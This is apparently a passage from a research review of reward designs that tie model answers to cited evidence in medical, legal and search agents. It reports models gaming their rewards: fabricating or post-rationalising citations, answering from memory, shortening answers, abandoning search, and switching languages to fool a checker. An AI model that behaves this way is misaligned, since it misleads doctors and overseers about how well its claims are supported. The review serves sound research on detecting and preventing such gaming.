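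All three versions began with supervised fine-tuning on 38,000 searches by larger models. These searches had reached the right answer, and a checker had found their evidence summaries largely supported. One version received no further training. The other two were then trained by reinforcement learning with GRPO on 12,000 further questions, one with a reward based only on the outcome and the other with a reward that also depended on a citation check.

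Chen and colleagues measured accuracy on four sets of medical questions and examined the evidence summaries for 800 of the questions. Their fabrication rate is the share of claims that cite nothing or cite passages that do not support them, as judged by GPT-5.5. Evidence completeness is an F1 score that compares the agent's claims with a list physicians drew up for each question, so it falls if the agent omits listed claims or adds others.

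| Training | Accuracy | Fabrication rate | Evidence completeness | Composite quality (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 69.6% | 16.5% | 65.1 | 3.42 |
| Outcome-only reward | 74.6% | 31.8% | 58.7 | 3.65 |
| Reward with citation check | 75.1% | 4.7% | 82.6 | 4.38 |

Outcome-only training raised accuracy by five points but nearly doubled the fabrication rate. The results were almost identical for a 14-billion-parameter version, whose fabrication rate rose from 15.2 to 30.5 percent.

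One of the paper's examples concerns a 62-year-old man with newly diagnosed type 2 diabetes and a previous heart attack. The outcome-only agent ran one search, found a guideline, and correctly recommended metformin with empagliflozin. Its evidence summary contained three claims, and only the one about the guideline had a citation. One of the uncited claims was that empagliflozin had reduced major cardiovascular events by 38 percent in a trial. In that trial, the drug reduced those events by 14 percent and cardiovascular deaths by 38 percent. A doctor who believed the summary would choose the right drugs but expect nearly three times the actual reduction in major cardiovascular events.

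The remaining claim, about how poor a patient's kidney function can be before the drug is unsuitable, was roughly right but had no citation, so it also counts as fabricated. "Fabrication" is therefore a harsh name for what the rate measures. The share of claims with any citation ranged from 72 to 98 percent across all the models compared. The published rate does not separate missing citations from misleading ones, so some of the increase may come from the agent leaving more claims uncited.

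The outcome-only reward permits either failure. A model that has learned a lot of medicine can answer many exam questions from parametric memory, which is what it can recall without reading a document.

The composite quality score would have concealed all this. It is the average of five ratings by GPT-5.5, and it rose from 3.42 to 3.65 under outcome-only training:

| Rating (0–5) | Fine-tuning only | Outcome-only reward | Reward with citation check |
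|---|---|---|---|
| Medical correctness | 3.78 | 4.38 | 4.35 |
| Relevance | 3.55 | 3.85 | 4.18 |
| Factual support | 3.25 | 2.82 | 4.55 |
| Internal consistency | 3.42 | 4.20 | 4.42 |
| Avoiding overclaiming | 3.10 | 3.00 | 4.40 |

In the composite score, gains in correctness, relevance and consistency outweighed worse results on support and overclaiming. Anyone who tracked only accuracy and the composite would have concluded that training was going well.

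### A reward that withholds credit for unsupported answers

The remedy makes credit for a correct answer conditional on the evidence summary. With the weights that Chen and colleagues used, the reward is

$$R = g\,r_{\text{acc}} + 0.2\,r_{\text{valid}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{faith}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{concise}}$$

where r_acc is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The gate g is 1 if every claim in the summary passes a citation check and 0 if any claim fails.

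For the citation check, a small entailment model estimates the probability that a cited passage entails the claim. A claim's score is the highest probability among the passages it cites, or zero if it cites none. The reward r_faith is the average of these scores if every claim scores above 0.7, and −0.5 otherwise.

The gate blocks the main shortcut, answering from memory and filling in the justification afterwards. Each claim is checked against its own citations, so it fails if a citation is missing or points to the wrong passage, even if the agent retrieved the right one. The threshold applies to each claim separately so that well-supported claims cannot make up for an invented one. An agent that avoids the search tools has no passages to cite and gets the −0.5.

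The other two terms apply to the searches. An agent could send vague queries and collect irrelevant text, so r_valid is the share of searches that return something sufficiently similar to the query. It could also search repeatedly and attach many citations to each claim, since only one of them has to pass. To discourage this, r_concise adds a penalty for searching, which equals −T/8 for T searches and never goes below −1.

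Suppose the agent answers the diabetes question correctly after three relevant searches, so r_valid is 1 and r_concise is −0.375. The checker gives its claims about the guideline and the kidney threshold 0.95 and 0.90. The third claim says that empagliflozin reduced major cardiovascular events by 38 percent and cites the trial report, which says 14 percent, so the checker gives it 0.40. The average of the three is 0.75, which would have passed a threshold of 0.7, but the third claim fails by itself. The reward is

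$$0 + 0.2(1) + 0.5(-0.5) + 0.1(-0.375) = -0.0875$$

If the agent writes 14 percent instead and the claim scores 0.91, the average becomes 0.92 and the reward rises to

$$1 + 0.2(1) + 0.5(0.92) + 0.1(-0.375) = 1.6225$$

The table also includes the same two summaries with a wrong final answer, and shows what each would earn without the gate and under the outcome-only reward.

| Answer and evidence summary | Full reward | Without the gate | Outcome-only |
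|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all three claims pass | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1 |
| Correct, one claim fails | −0.09 | 0.91 | 1 |
| Wrong, all three claims pass | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0 |
| Wrong, one claim fails | −0.09 | −0.09 | 0 |

The full reward scores a wrong answer with a supported summary well above a correct answer with one bad claim. Once a claim fails, the answer's correctness no longer affects the score. If every sampled summary failed, the agent would learn nothing about which answers were correct, which is one reason to fine-tune it on well-cited examples first. At the fine-tuned model's fabrication rate of 16.5 percent, about 58 percent of three-claim summaries would pass if claims failed independently.

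However, the formula does not reward completeness, so a very short summary could score as well as a thorough one. An agent that simply deletes the claim about the trial receives 1.625, marginally more than one that corrects it. The trained agent evidently did not exploit this much, because its evidence completeness of 82.6 is possible only if it covered at least 70 percent of the physicians' claims on average.

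### Which parts of the reward mattered

Chen and colleagues retrained the agent with parts of the reward removed:

| Reward | Accuracy | Fabrication rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 75.1% | 4.7% |
| Without the gate | 75.0% | 12.8% |
| Without the gate or r_faith | 74.8% | 28.5% |
| Without r_valid | 73.4% | 6.5% |
| Without r_concise | 74.9% | 5.8% |

They stress that the gate is necessary, and it does cut the fabrication rate by more than half, but adding r_faith alone had already produced a larger drop, from 28.5 to 12.8 percent. The terms for search quality contribute little to citation quality by themselves. Adding or removing the citation terms hardly changes accuracy, so on these questions the agent did not have to give up correct answers to support its claims.

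They also looked for signs of reward hacking. The agent might have made its claims vaguer, since vague claims are easier to support, but it averaged 2.3 specific medical entities per sentence, slightly more than the outcome-only version's 2.1. It also didn't noticeably start writing the answer into its search queries to retrieve passages that agreed with it. The agent did hedge when they doubled the weight on r_faith to 1.0. Accuracy then fell to 74.1 percent, but evidence completeness rose to 86.2, so the problem didn't show up in that measure.

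The benefits seem to extend beyond exam questions. On 1,000 patient conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark of medical advice, outcome-only training barely changed the safety score (50.5 to 51.3), while the full reward raised it to 64.5.

Models did most of this scoring, with GPT-5.5 judging the fabrication rate, the completeness of the evidence and the HealthBench responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave similar fabrication rates, 32.5 percent for the outcome-only version and 5.2 percent for the full version, so the results do not depend much on the choice of judge. Two physicians also reviewed 300 cited claims and agreed with GPT-5.5 on 91.3 percent of them. They found 29.9 percent of the outcome-only agent's claims unsupported, compared with 5.2 percent of the full agent's. Their review supports the direction of the difference but is weak evidence for the exact rates, even though their figures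 are close to the automatic ones, because the sample contained no uncited claims and deliberately included extra suspected fabrications.

The checker inside the reward is less reliable. On 200 annotated pairs, it caught 84 percent of unsupported claims, and 87.5 percent of the claims it flagged were in fact unsupported. Some invented claims will therefore pass the check, and some well-supported answers will lose all their credit because of one wrongly flagged claim.

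The gate also checks only the evidence summary, not the reasoning between searches or the final answer. In the paper's example of a fully grounded response to the diabetes question, the final answer recommends 10 mg of empagliflozin daily, a dose that appears in none of the three quoted passages. It is the usual starting dose, but the agent presumably supplied it from memory, and a prescriber would rely on it.

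### Does the evidence drive the answer?

A claim can agree perfectly with its citation even if the agent settled on the claim before looking for a citation. Chen and colleagues tested how much the answers depended on the search results by replacing the retrieved passages with passages from unrelated questions. In another condition, they removed the text entirely.

| Accuracy with | Normal passages | Irrelevant passages | No text |
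|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 69.6% | 61.3% | 57.9% |
| Outcome-only reward | 74.6% | 69.4% | 67.8% |
| Reward with citation check | 75.1% | 58.5% | 54.6% |

Irrelevant passages lowered the full model's score by about 17 points and the outcome-only model's by about 5. These differences are approximate because the test used 800 questions, while the scores for normal passages probably come from the complete benchmarks, whose averages they match to the second decimal. Comparing the two models only on irrelevant passages avoids this problem, and the outcome-only model scores 11 points higher.

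The outcome-only model evidently did not need the passages for most of the questions it got right. This fits the idea that it answered from memory and added its justifications afterwards, but does not quite prove it, because a model could use a good passage when it has one and fall back on memory when it does not. The full model does depend on what it retrieves. Some of its losses may come from irrelevant text misleading it, or from following its instructions to state when evidence is insufficient, which the accuracy score would count as an error. Dependence is also a drawback when searches return nothing, since the full model is then 13 points less accurate than the outcome-only one.

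None of this establishes where a particular claim came from. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the cited passage supports the statement, and faithful only if the passage also influenced the model to make it. A model that already knows that Berlin is the capital of Germany may state this from memory and then cite a passage that supports it, which they call post-rationalization. The citation is correct but unfaithful, and comparing the claim with the passage cannot reveal the problem. The gate in MedAgent-R1 has this limitation, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

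Wallat and colleagues devised a test that does not rely on such a comparison. They took a few words from a model's answer, added them to a passage the model had not cited, and asked the question again. If the model then cites the altered passage, it was probably matching words. Command R+, which Cohere trained specifically to cite documents, cited the altered passage in up to 57 percent of cases.

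Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added a control without the planted words and applied the test to search agents. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article about Ledger. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the Ledger article was still in the prompt. Planted words drew the citation away for 9 to 15 percent of claims on three Wikipedia question sets and 3 percent on one drawn from the wider web.

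They compared that model with three search agents that other groups had trained from it with rewards based mainly on the final answer. If such training generally encouraged agents to attach citations afterwards, these agents should have done worse. Two, Search-R1 and ReSearch, did not differ significantly from the original model on any set. The third, R-Search, was three points worse on the web questions but not significantly different elsewhere. The experiment could reliably detect changes of about seven points, so it would very probably have detected an increase as large as the one in MedAgent-R1.

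The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Chen and colleagues also tested Search-R1 on their medical questions and measured a fabrication rate of 25.2 percent, compared with 17.7 percent for Qwen2.5-7B with ordinary retrieval. But Khan and Bhuyan supplied five fixed passages instead of letting the agents search, and discarded every answer that did not have exactly one citation per sentence, so their test could not detect an agent that searches too little or leaves its claims uncited. The outcome-only agent did both in the diabetes example. Outcome-only training may make agents support their claims less often without changing how they choose among passages when required to cite one.

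The planting test is also ambiguous, because the altered cartoon summary does contain the words of the claim, so a model that cites it could be following the instruction to answer from the passages. Khan and Bhuyan still suggest using the test during training and penalizing the policy when its citation follows the planted words. *Search-G1* (2026) rewards reliance on evidence differently, by adding a bonus to correct answers that involved a search. The bonus grows with how sensitive the answer is to the evidence and shrinks if the model could have answered without searching.

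### Amazon's study of search agents

*Beyond Correctness* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study mostly by researchers at Amazon, examined the reasoning between searches, which the gate in MedAgent-R1 does not check. It scored agents that answer short factual questions using Wikipedia on whether their queries follow from their reasoning, whether their reasoning takes account of the retrieved text, and whether their answers follow from their reasoning.

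Search-R1's queries usually matched its reasoning, but it was much worse at using the text it retrieved. When asked for the title of Louisa Goldman's husband, it retrieved a passage naming Samuel Sachs and Louisa Goldman as the parents of a banker. It then stated that the results contained nothing about Goldman's husband, repeated the search, and eventually answered "partner", the son's position at Goldman Sachs.

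Their remedy adds small bonuses to Search-R1's reward for a correct answer. The correct answer earns 1 point, reasoning that takes account of the retrieved text earns up to 0.05, and an answer that follows from the reasoning earns up to 0.02. A correct answer that ignores the evidence thus keeps nearly all its credit, whereas in MedAgent-R1 it would lose the whole point. Even so, the bonus for using retrieved text had a clear effect when they added it alone:

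| Average over seven question sets | Exact-match accuracy | Reasoning takes account of retrieved text |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 0.431 | 0.608 |
| Search-R1 with a format reward | 0.436 | 0.363 |
| Search-R1 with the bonus for using retrieved text | 0.447 | 0.697 |

The gain in accuracy is small but appeared again in three repeated runs, which scored between 0.442 and 0.446.

These results support the diagnosis in MedAgent-R1 but do not reproduce its central finding. Xu and colleagues tested agents only after outcome-based training, so their results show that such agents often neglect evidence, but not that training made them worse. Their nearest evidence of a decline comes from a version of Search-R1 that was also rewarded for formatting its output correctly. It was slightly more accurate than ordinary Search-R1 but often searched again without discussing what it had found. *HaPRL* (2026)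 reports a partly similar result for agents that search images. On the hardest questions, outcome-only training raised accuracy but lowered search quality, although average search quality across all the tests barely changed. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) makes the same diagnosis for agents that do long web searches.

The timing of the bonus mattered too. When Xu and colleagues applied it from the start of training, the score for using retrieved text reached 0.766, but accuracy was only 0.433. Delaying it until after the first pass through the training data gave a better balance between the two. They describe the early version as reward hacking, but the evidence for that is modest, because accuracy was no lower than Search-R1's and, as they also suggest, the policy may have explored too little.

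However, their scoring could be hacked. The bonus was awarded by a model trained to copy the verdicts of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had been prompted to judge only whether the reasoning "considers the retrieved information". An agent could meet that criterion by mentioning a passage and then drawing a conclusion that the passage does not support.

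## Scoring diagnoses and legal answers by entailment

Entailment rewards are older than the current reasoning models and search agents. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, trained models to summarise BBC news articles in one sentence, and rewarded each summary according to an automated checker's estimate of the probability that the article entailed it. For their largest model, the share of summaries the checker judged entailed rose from 63.9 to 94.7 percent. Human raters, judging summaries of 100 articles, found that the share with full support rose only from 27.3 to 56.6 percent. Of the 39 summaries that most raters still rejected, 28 had added a detail such as a name, a number or a job title that was not in the article, and the checker had passed most of these. The smallest model learned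 to raise its reward by writing summaries about half as long as the reference ones.

In MedAgent-R1, one claim that fails the entailment check cancels the credit for a correct answer. EvidenceRL, which Tamo, Lu and colleagues introduced in March 2026, adds the entailment and correctness scores, so a high score on one can make up for a low score on the other.

### From a patient record to a score

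In the medical part of the study, a model reads the hospital record of an intensive care patient and lists five heart diagnoses in order of likelihood, with a paragraph of reasoning for each. The record has sections such as history, physical examination, imaging and electrocardiogram. Tamo and colleagues removed the sections that state the final diagnosis.

The checker is a version of PubMedBERT, a small model that its developers trained on biomedical papers, with further training on labelled examples of entailment. Such models can read only a few hundred words at a time, so a whole record will not fit. EvidenceRL therefore takes the patient's core history and pairs it with one other piece of evidence at a time, either a section of the record or a retrieved document. For each pairing i, the checker estimates how probable it is that the text entails the model's claim and how probable it is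 that the text contradicts it. The score for the pairing is the difference:

$$s_i = P_i(\text{entails}) - P_i(\text{contradicts})$$

Each s_i runs from −1 to 1. The grounding score g is the s_i furthest from zero, with its sign kept. Suppose a model diagnoses heart failure, and pairing that diagnosis with the imaging, the electrocardiogram and the physical examination gives scores of 0.90, −0.05 and −0.55. Then g is 0.90. If the physical examination had scored −0.95, g would have been −0.95, even though the imaging supported the diagnosis.

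For the legal part, Tamo and colleagues used multiple-choice questions from RegLab's *Bar Exam QA*, a public set of 1,195 questions from past American bar exams. A law student had found a supporting legal passage for each question. A general-purpose entailment checker compares every sentence of the model's reasoning with that passage, and g is the average result.

The full reward has three parts, with weights of 1, 1 and 2:

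$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{correct}} + 2\cdot\frac{g+1}{2}$$

R_format is 1 if the output has the required structure and 0 otherwise. On bar-exam questions, R_correct is 1 for the right letter and 0 for a wrong one. On diagnoses, R_correct is the share of the model's top three diagnoses that match the hospital's diagnosis codes, and g is the average for the same three. The fraction at the end rescales g to between 0 and 1. Each GRPO group has eight answers.

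### When a wrong answer outscores a correct one

With these weights, the reward for an output with the right format simplifies to 2 + R_correct + g, so a wrong answer outscores a correct one whenever its grounding score g is more than one point higher. The table gives examples calculated from the published weights, not measured rewards. The last column shows a multiplicative reward for comparison.

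| Answer | g | EvidenceRL reward | Multiplicative reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, supported | 0.9 | 3.9 | 1.90 |
| Wrong, supported | 0.9 | 2.9 | 0.32 |
| Correct, contradicted | −0.8 | 2.2 | 0.20 |
| Wrong, contradicted | −0.8 | 1.2 | 0.03 |

If these four answers formed a GRPO group, training would reinforce the wrong but supported answer (advantage +0.35) and discourage the correct but contradicted one (−0.35).

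Whether this is desirable depends on how the answer is used. If a doctor will check the reasoning against the record, a wrong diagnosis built on real findings is fairly easy to correct. A correct diagnosis whose reasoning contradicts the record was probably a guess, and reinforcing it may teach the model little about diagnosing other patients. But if a system acts on the diagnosis without review, the correct diagnosis is plainly better. Even a human reader can be misled, and Tamo and colleagues warn that well-cited reasoning may look authoritative when its conclusion is wrong.

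Imperfect labels are another reason to give support a large weight. EvidenceRL decides whether a diagnosis matches the hospital's codes by measuring how similar the two phrases are in meaning. Tamo and colleagues compared these decisions with those of a language-model judge on 24,896 pairs of phrases. The judge agreed with 98.0 percent of the matches that EvidenceRL accepted (its precision), but EvidenceRL recognised only 58.0 percent of the matches that the judge accepted. Many good diagnoses in unexpected wording therefore earn nothing for correctness, though the grounding term gives them some credit.

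Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, argue against adding the scores, because a policy could then improve its support at the expense of correctness. Their reward for a medical search agent multiplies a base score for the answer by one plus the support score, so that support should add little when the answer is wrong. The last column of the table applies their formula, assuming that the wrong answer shares no words with the reference. The protection is incomplete because one sixth of the base score depends only on the answer's length. A wrong answer of 80 characters or more therefore has a nonzero base score for support to multiply, and in this example it scores higher than the correct but contradicted answer.

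A simpler way to protect correctness is to give support a small weight. *GLoC-EHR* (2026), another training method for reasoning about patient records, adds the answer and evidence scores with weights of 1 and 0.15. Its evidence check compares words instead of estimating entailment and requires the cited phrase and the record to match on negations such as "no history of".

### Separating lucky guesses from grounded errors

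An accuracy figure cannot show which of these trades a model has made, so Tamo and colleagues sort answers into six cells according to correctness and grounding score:

| | High score (above 0.5) | Middling score | Low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | Evidence-based | Weakly supported, correct | Lucky guess |
| **Wrong** | Grounded error | Weakly supported, wrong | Hallucination |

"Hallucination" is narrower here than in ordinary use, because it covers only wrong answers, although the justification for a lucky guess is unsupported too.

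They also report Faithfulness, the share of correct answers that are evidence-based. It excludes wrong answers, so a model can raise its score by getting fewer unsupported answers right, without producing more supported ones.

### Results on diagnoses and bar-exam questions

Tamo and colleagues trained five open models on 3,700 patients and tested them on 1,000 others. They measured accuracy with F1@3, which combines the share of a model's top three diagnoses that are right with the share of the patient's actual diagnoses they include. Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest model, improved most. Its F1@3 rose from 37.0 to 54.5, slightly above the untrained Llama-3.3-70B's 51.3. The evidence-based share of its diagnoses rose from 31.8 to 61.6 percent, and hallucinations fell nearly fivefold, to 2.4 percent.

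The Gemma models gained less. Gemma-3-27B rose from 52.2 to 54.9 on F1@3 and from 37.1 to 46.2 on the average grounding score, which the study multiplies by 100.

Even for Llama-3.2-3B, most of the remaining errors had strong support. The published shares imply that about 24 percent of its top-three diagnoses were grounded errors after training, while the other two kinds of wrong answer made up less than 6 percent. Some of the grounded errors may be diagnoses that the hospital's codes left out, but a high grounding score is still not a reliable sign that a diagnosis is right.

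The legal results show the trade-off more clearly. The caption of the results table gives 173 test questions, but the percentages and error margins fit 117. A public copy of the test questions, *Bar Exam QA (MTEB format)*, has question numbers that run up to 116, which also suggests 117 if the numbering starts at zero. On that assumption, the published percentages convert to the following counts before and after training:

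| Model | Correct | Evidence-based | Lucky guesses | Grounded errors | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 50 → 59 | 16 → 31 | 11 → 7 | 18 → 24 | 18 → 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67 → 71 | 22 → 48 | 15 → 5 | 8 → 26 | 12 → 7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 56 → 57 | 23 → 31 | 8 → 8 | 22 → 25 | 12 → 7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 71 → 71 | 26 → 44 | 14 → 11 | 20 → 27 | 6 → 8 |

(The published figures for the trained Llama-3.2-3B disagree slightly, so two of its counts may be off by about two.)

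Evidence-based answers and grounded errors both increased for every model. Grounded errors more than tripled for Llama-3.1-8B and made up over half of its wrong answers after training. The reward had mostly trained this model to write reasoning that agrees with the legal passage, whether or not it then chose the right option. It answered only four more questions correctly than before, far too few to distinguish from chance in a test of this size. Gemma-3-12B answered no more questions correctly than before and hallucinated slightly more.

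The trained Llama-3.1-8B looks better when measured by faithfulness, scoring 67.6 percent against 61.5 percent for the untrained Llama-3.3-70B. But the larger model gave more evidence-based answers, 59 to the smaller model's 48. It scores lower only because it also answered many more questions correctly without strong support.

The models may also have seen the questions before. According to *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark* (2025), which introduced the question set, the public questions appear in the auxiliary training data of the MMLU benchmark. That could inflate accuracy both before and after training, but it would not explain why the reasoning agreed more with the passages after training.

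### Rewarding correctness, support or both

For comparison, Tamo and colleagues used DPO to train the same models to prefer well-supported answers, regardless of correctness. They had eight models diagnose each training patient and paired the answers with the highest and lowest grounding scores, keeping 2,292 pairs with a large gap. They also ran GRPO without the grounding reward on three of the models. Each cell below gives F1@3 followed by the average grounding score.

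| Model | Correctness only (GRPO) | Grounding only (DPO) | Both (GRPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.5 / 56.4 | 38.7 / 62.4 | 54.5 / 77.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | – | 39.7 / 51.4 | 53.9 / 58.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.7 / 39.4 | 46.3 / 68.9 | 46.8 / 54.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 54.2 / 25.8 | 47.9 / 37.6 | 49.3 / 38.0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | – | 53.1 / 62.5 | 54.9 / 46.2 |

For the two Llama models, the combined reward was much better than training on grounding alone, by both measures. But for Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-27B, training on grounding alone gave clearly higher grounding scores and a higher share of evidence-based diagnoses (47.6 against 42.4 percent for the smaller model, 48.5 against 44.4 for the larger), while F1@3 was less than two points lower. The training methods also differed, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the rewards. With DPO, the models imitated text from other models,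 some of them much stronger, while with GRPO, each model learned from its own answers.

The correctness-only runs give a cleaner comparison. Adding the grounding reward lowered accuracy by about three points for two of the models and nearly five for Gemma-3-12B. Tamo and colleagues describe this loss as small, but their claim that EvidenceRL does not sacrifice accuracy holds only in comparison with the untrained models.

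Training on correctness alone raised Llama-3.2-3B's grounding score from 45.3 to 56.4, but outcome-only training in MedAgent-R1 nearly doubled the rate of fabrication. The tasks may explain the difference. A heart diagnosis is a claim about the patient, and the prompt contains the evidence for it, so a model that gets better at diagnosis will tend to make claims that the record supports. An exam question about drug treatment can have a correct answer that does not depend on any particular passage.

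Tamo and colleagues also fine-tuned the models to imitate 4,534 sample answers, each with at least two evidence-based diagnoses among its top three, but this worked badly. The grounding score of Gemma-3-27B fell from 37.1 to 1.2, and its F1@3 from 52.2 to 36.6. Tamo and colleagues suggest that the models learned the format of a cited answer but not how evidence relates to a diagnosis.

### How far to trust the grounding scores

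The same checker supplied the reward and produced the main grounding results, so a model that had learned to exploit the checker's mistakes would look better grounded. To test for this, Tamo and colleagues scored the diagnoses again with a different checker, DeBERTa-v3-large. All five models still improved, but the gains in evidence-based diagnoses ranged from only 1.0 to 16.0 percentage points. Under the original checker, Llama-3.2-3B had gained almost 30 points. Tamo and colleagues attribute the difference to DeBERTa's lack of biomedical training. That may explain part of the difference, but overfitting to the reward would also produce smaller gains under a different checker.

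Tamo and colleagues rely on automatic measures throughout. Doctors who read the reasoning might find less support for it than the checker did, as human raters did with the trained model's summaries in Roit and colleagues' study. Those summarisation results do not carry over directly, because Roit and colleagues used an older, general-purpose checker and asked raters to reject a summary for any slight error.

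Keeping only the strongest match makes the score more generous. An imaging report that firmly supports a diagnosis can outweigh a milder contradiction from the physical examination, as in the heart-failure example. On the bar-exam questions, the trained Llama-3.1-8B's grounding score averaged 18.9 over all its sentences, but 51.9 when only the strongest match counted. Because the six-cell classification also uses the strongest match, it can count an answer as evidence-based even when much of the answer's reasoning has little support.

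Entailment also favours vague claims. In one published case, a man had chest pain, a 90 percent blockage in a coronary artery and raised troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. His first recorded diagnosis was an acute heart attack. The EvidenceRL model put "myocardial ischemia" first, meaning a poor blood supply to the heart, and scored 0.93. The fine-tuned model named a specific type of heart attack, which is closer to the recorded diagnosis, but scored −0.35. The models' reasoning also differed, so the wording of the diagnosis may not explain the whole gap. But Roit and colleagues saw the same tendency in summaries, where "landed in Florida" became "returned to Earth" during training. In 27 of the 60 changes they examined, the model had dropped a detail.

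A policy can also pass the check by copying its evidence. In MedAgent-R1, Chen and colleagues found only slightly more overlap in wording between claims and evidence after training with the citation check (0.34) than after fine-tuning alone (0.31). The score also doesn't measure whether the record is true, so a false entry can support a false diagnosis.

Better checkers do not necessarily make better rewards. Ji and colleagues trained a medical search agent with four different checkers, including a close relative of the one in EvidenceRL. This related checker labelled 84.1 percent of its test examples correctly, but each example pairs a single sentence from hospital notes with a short statement, which is easier to judge than a paragraph of reasoning against a section of a record. Another checker, which used the probabilities of a medical language model, called at least 97 percent of claims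 neutral, so the support score was almost always zero and gave the agent nothing to learn from.

GPT-4o-mini gave much more decisive verdicts, and the agent learned to exploit them. Its answers shrank from 394 to 130 characters on average, since a shorter answer makes fewer claims that the evidence could contradict. When Ji and colleagues penalised short answers, the agent stopped searching on 98 percent of questions. After they added a bonus for searching and then a limit on steps, 64 percent of its answers were in Chinese, apparently because the checker worked in English. All this happened with the multiplicative reward, so multiplying the scores does not prevent reward hacking.

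Ji and colleagues conclude that a moderately generous checker trains better models than a very generous one. The evidence is thin, because they ran each configuration only once. With a different base model, the PubMedBERT checker passed 85 percent of claims without causing any of these problems. The agent whose checker gave no usable signal also wrote answers about as similar to doctors' reference answers as the best agent did (0.599 versus 0.600 on a standard measure), so it is doubtful that the checkers' verdicts improved the answers.

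### GRACE: quoting the evidence or admitting that it is missing

EvidenceRL requires five diagnoses or a letter from A to D, even when the evidence cannot settle the question. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, published in January, train models to decide first whether the retrieved passages are sufficient. If they are, the model quotes the key sentences and then answers. If they are not, it has to flag this, after which it may still offer an answer from memory. The reward builds up in stages:

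| Output | Reward |
|---|---|
| Invalid format | 0 |
| Wrong decision about whether the evidence is sufficient | 0.5 |
| Correctly flags that evidence is missing | 1.5 |
| Correctly decides to use the evidence | 1.5 + αE + βA |

E measures how closely the quoted sentences overlap with those that human annotators marked as the key evidence, and A measures the overlap between the answer and the reference answer. α and β are their weights. Because the reward compares text with annotations, GRACE needs no entailment checker during training and avoids the errors a checker would make. But few datasets have such annotations, and a model that finds equally good evidence elsewhere in the passages gets little credit for it. The reward also doesn't test whether the answer follows from the quoted sentences.

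Zhao and colleagues replaced the supporting passages in about half of the training examples with similar but unhelpful ones, to teach models when to flag missing evidence. They trained two models and tested them on HotpotQA, which has questions about Wikipedia, and QASPER, which has questions about research papers. The table shows the percentage of questions with sufficient evidence that each model answered correctly, and the percentage of questions without it that the model flagged, before and after training.

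| Model and test | Correct when evidence is present | Flagged when evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA | 89.5 → 91.6 | 60.8 → 66.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, QASPER | 78.8 → 74.3 | 42.2 → 74.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HotpotQA | 27.4 → 88.9 | 89.2 → 44.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, QASPER | 70.6 → 70.1 | 30.7 → 74.5 |

On research papers, both models became much better at detecting missing evidence. On HotpotQA, Llama-3.1-8B became worse at this. Before training, it answered few questions correctly but flagged most of those that lacked evidence. After training, it answered well when it had the evidence but failed to flag more than half of the questions that lacked it. Balancing the training examples evidently does not guarantee that a model will both answer well and flag missing evidence.

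But abstention needs its own reward. Zhao and colleagues also tested ARENA, an earlier method whose reward does not account for missing evidence. A version based on an 8-billion-parameter model correctly answered 87.8 percent of the HotpotQA questions when the evidence was present, but flagged none of the questions whose evidence was missing.

GRACE does not score what a model writes after it correctly flags missing evidence. Zhao and colleagues did this to avoid rewarding memorisation, but it means that a model can invent an answer after a disclaimer without penalty. The user at least gets a warning, which EvidenceRL never provides.

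Zhao and colleagues also retrained Qwen3-4B with a stricter reward that gave credit only for exact matches with the annotated sentences and reference answers. On HotpotQA, the overlap between the model's quotations and the annotated evidence dropped from 70.4 to 21.8 percent, probably because exact quotations were too rare to learn from. Its accuracy on questions with sufficient evidence was 92.6 percent, compared with 91.6 percent under the normal reward.

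## Rewarding the share of supported claims in long answers

EvidenceRL and GRACE compare a model's output with reference material fixed in advance, such as a patient's record or a set of annotated sentences. An open question like "What is the Bellevue Hospital Center?" comes with no such material, and a good answer may contain forty claims. To train models on long answers like these, researchers have used factual precision (the share of claims that are supported) as a reward.

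### Early training on factual precision

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, used FActScore to rank a model's own answers. They collected ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people and scored each biography. They then paired biographies of the same person, making up to 45 pairs per person, and trained on these pairs with DPO, using the higher-scoring biography as the preferred answer.

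On biographies of other people, Llama-2-7B's precision was 89.5 percent after this training and 70.1 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. Correct facts per biography rose from 12.2 to 17.1 while incorrect ones fell from 5.2 to 2.0, so the improvement did not come simply from writing less. Human checkers confirmed the improvement for an older model, Llama-1-7B, rating 58 percent of its facts correct before the training and 85 percent after.

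A second version ranked the biographies by the model's own confidence in its claims. Its precision reached 84.6 percent, but it stated 11.3 correct facts per biography, fewer than before training. The two versions look fairly similar on precision alone.

Biographies are also an easy test, because nearly every fact in them concerns the right person. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried the approach on general instructions with Llama-2-70B. Training on factuality pairs alone raised precision on fact-seeking instructions from 38.6 to 48.2 percent. A GPT-4 judge preferred the resulting answers to those of a model trained on ordinary instruction-following preferences 40.8 percent of the time, compared with 27.1 percent for the starting model. The factuality training therefore made answers more helpful, though by less than ordinary preference training did.

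Lin and colleagues also found that the preferred answers should come from the model itself. They trained a smaller Llama-2 model to prefer more accurate biographies written with the help of retrieved documents, and its precision fell from 35.7 to 23.5 percent. They suggest that the model learned to state facts it had not already learned. This favours online training, which uses only the model's own answers.

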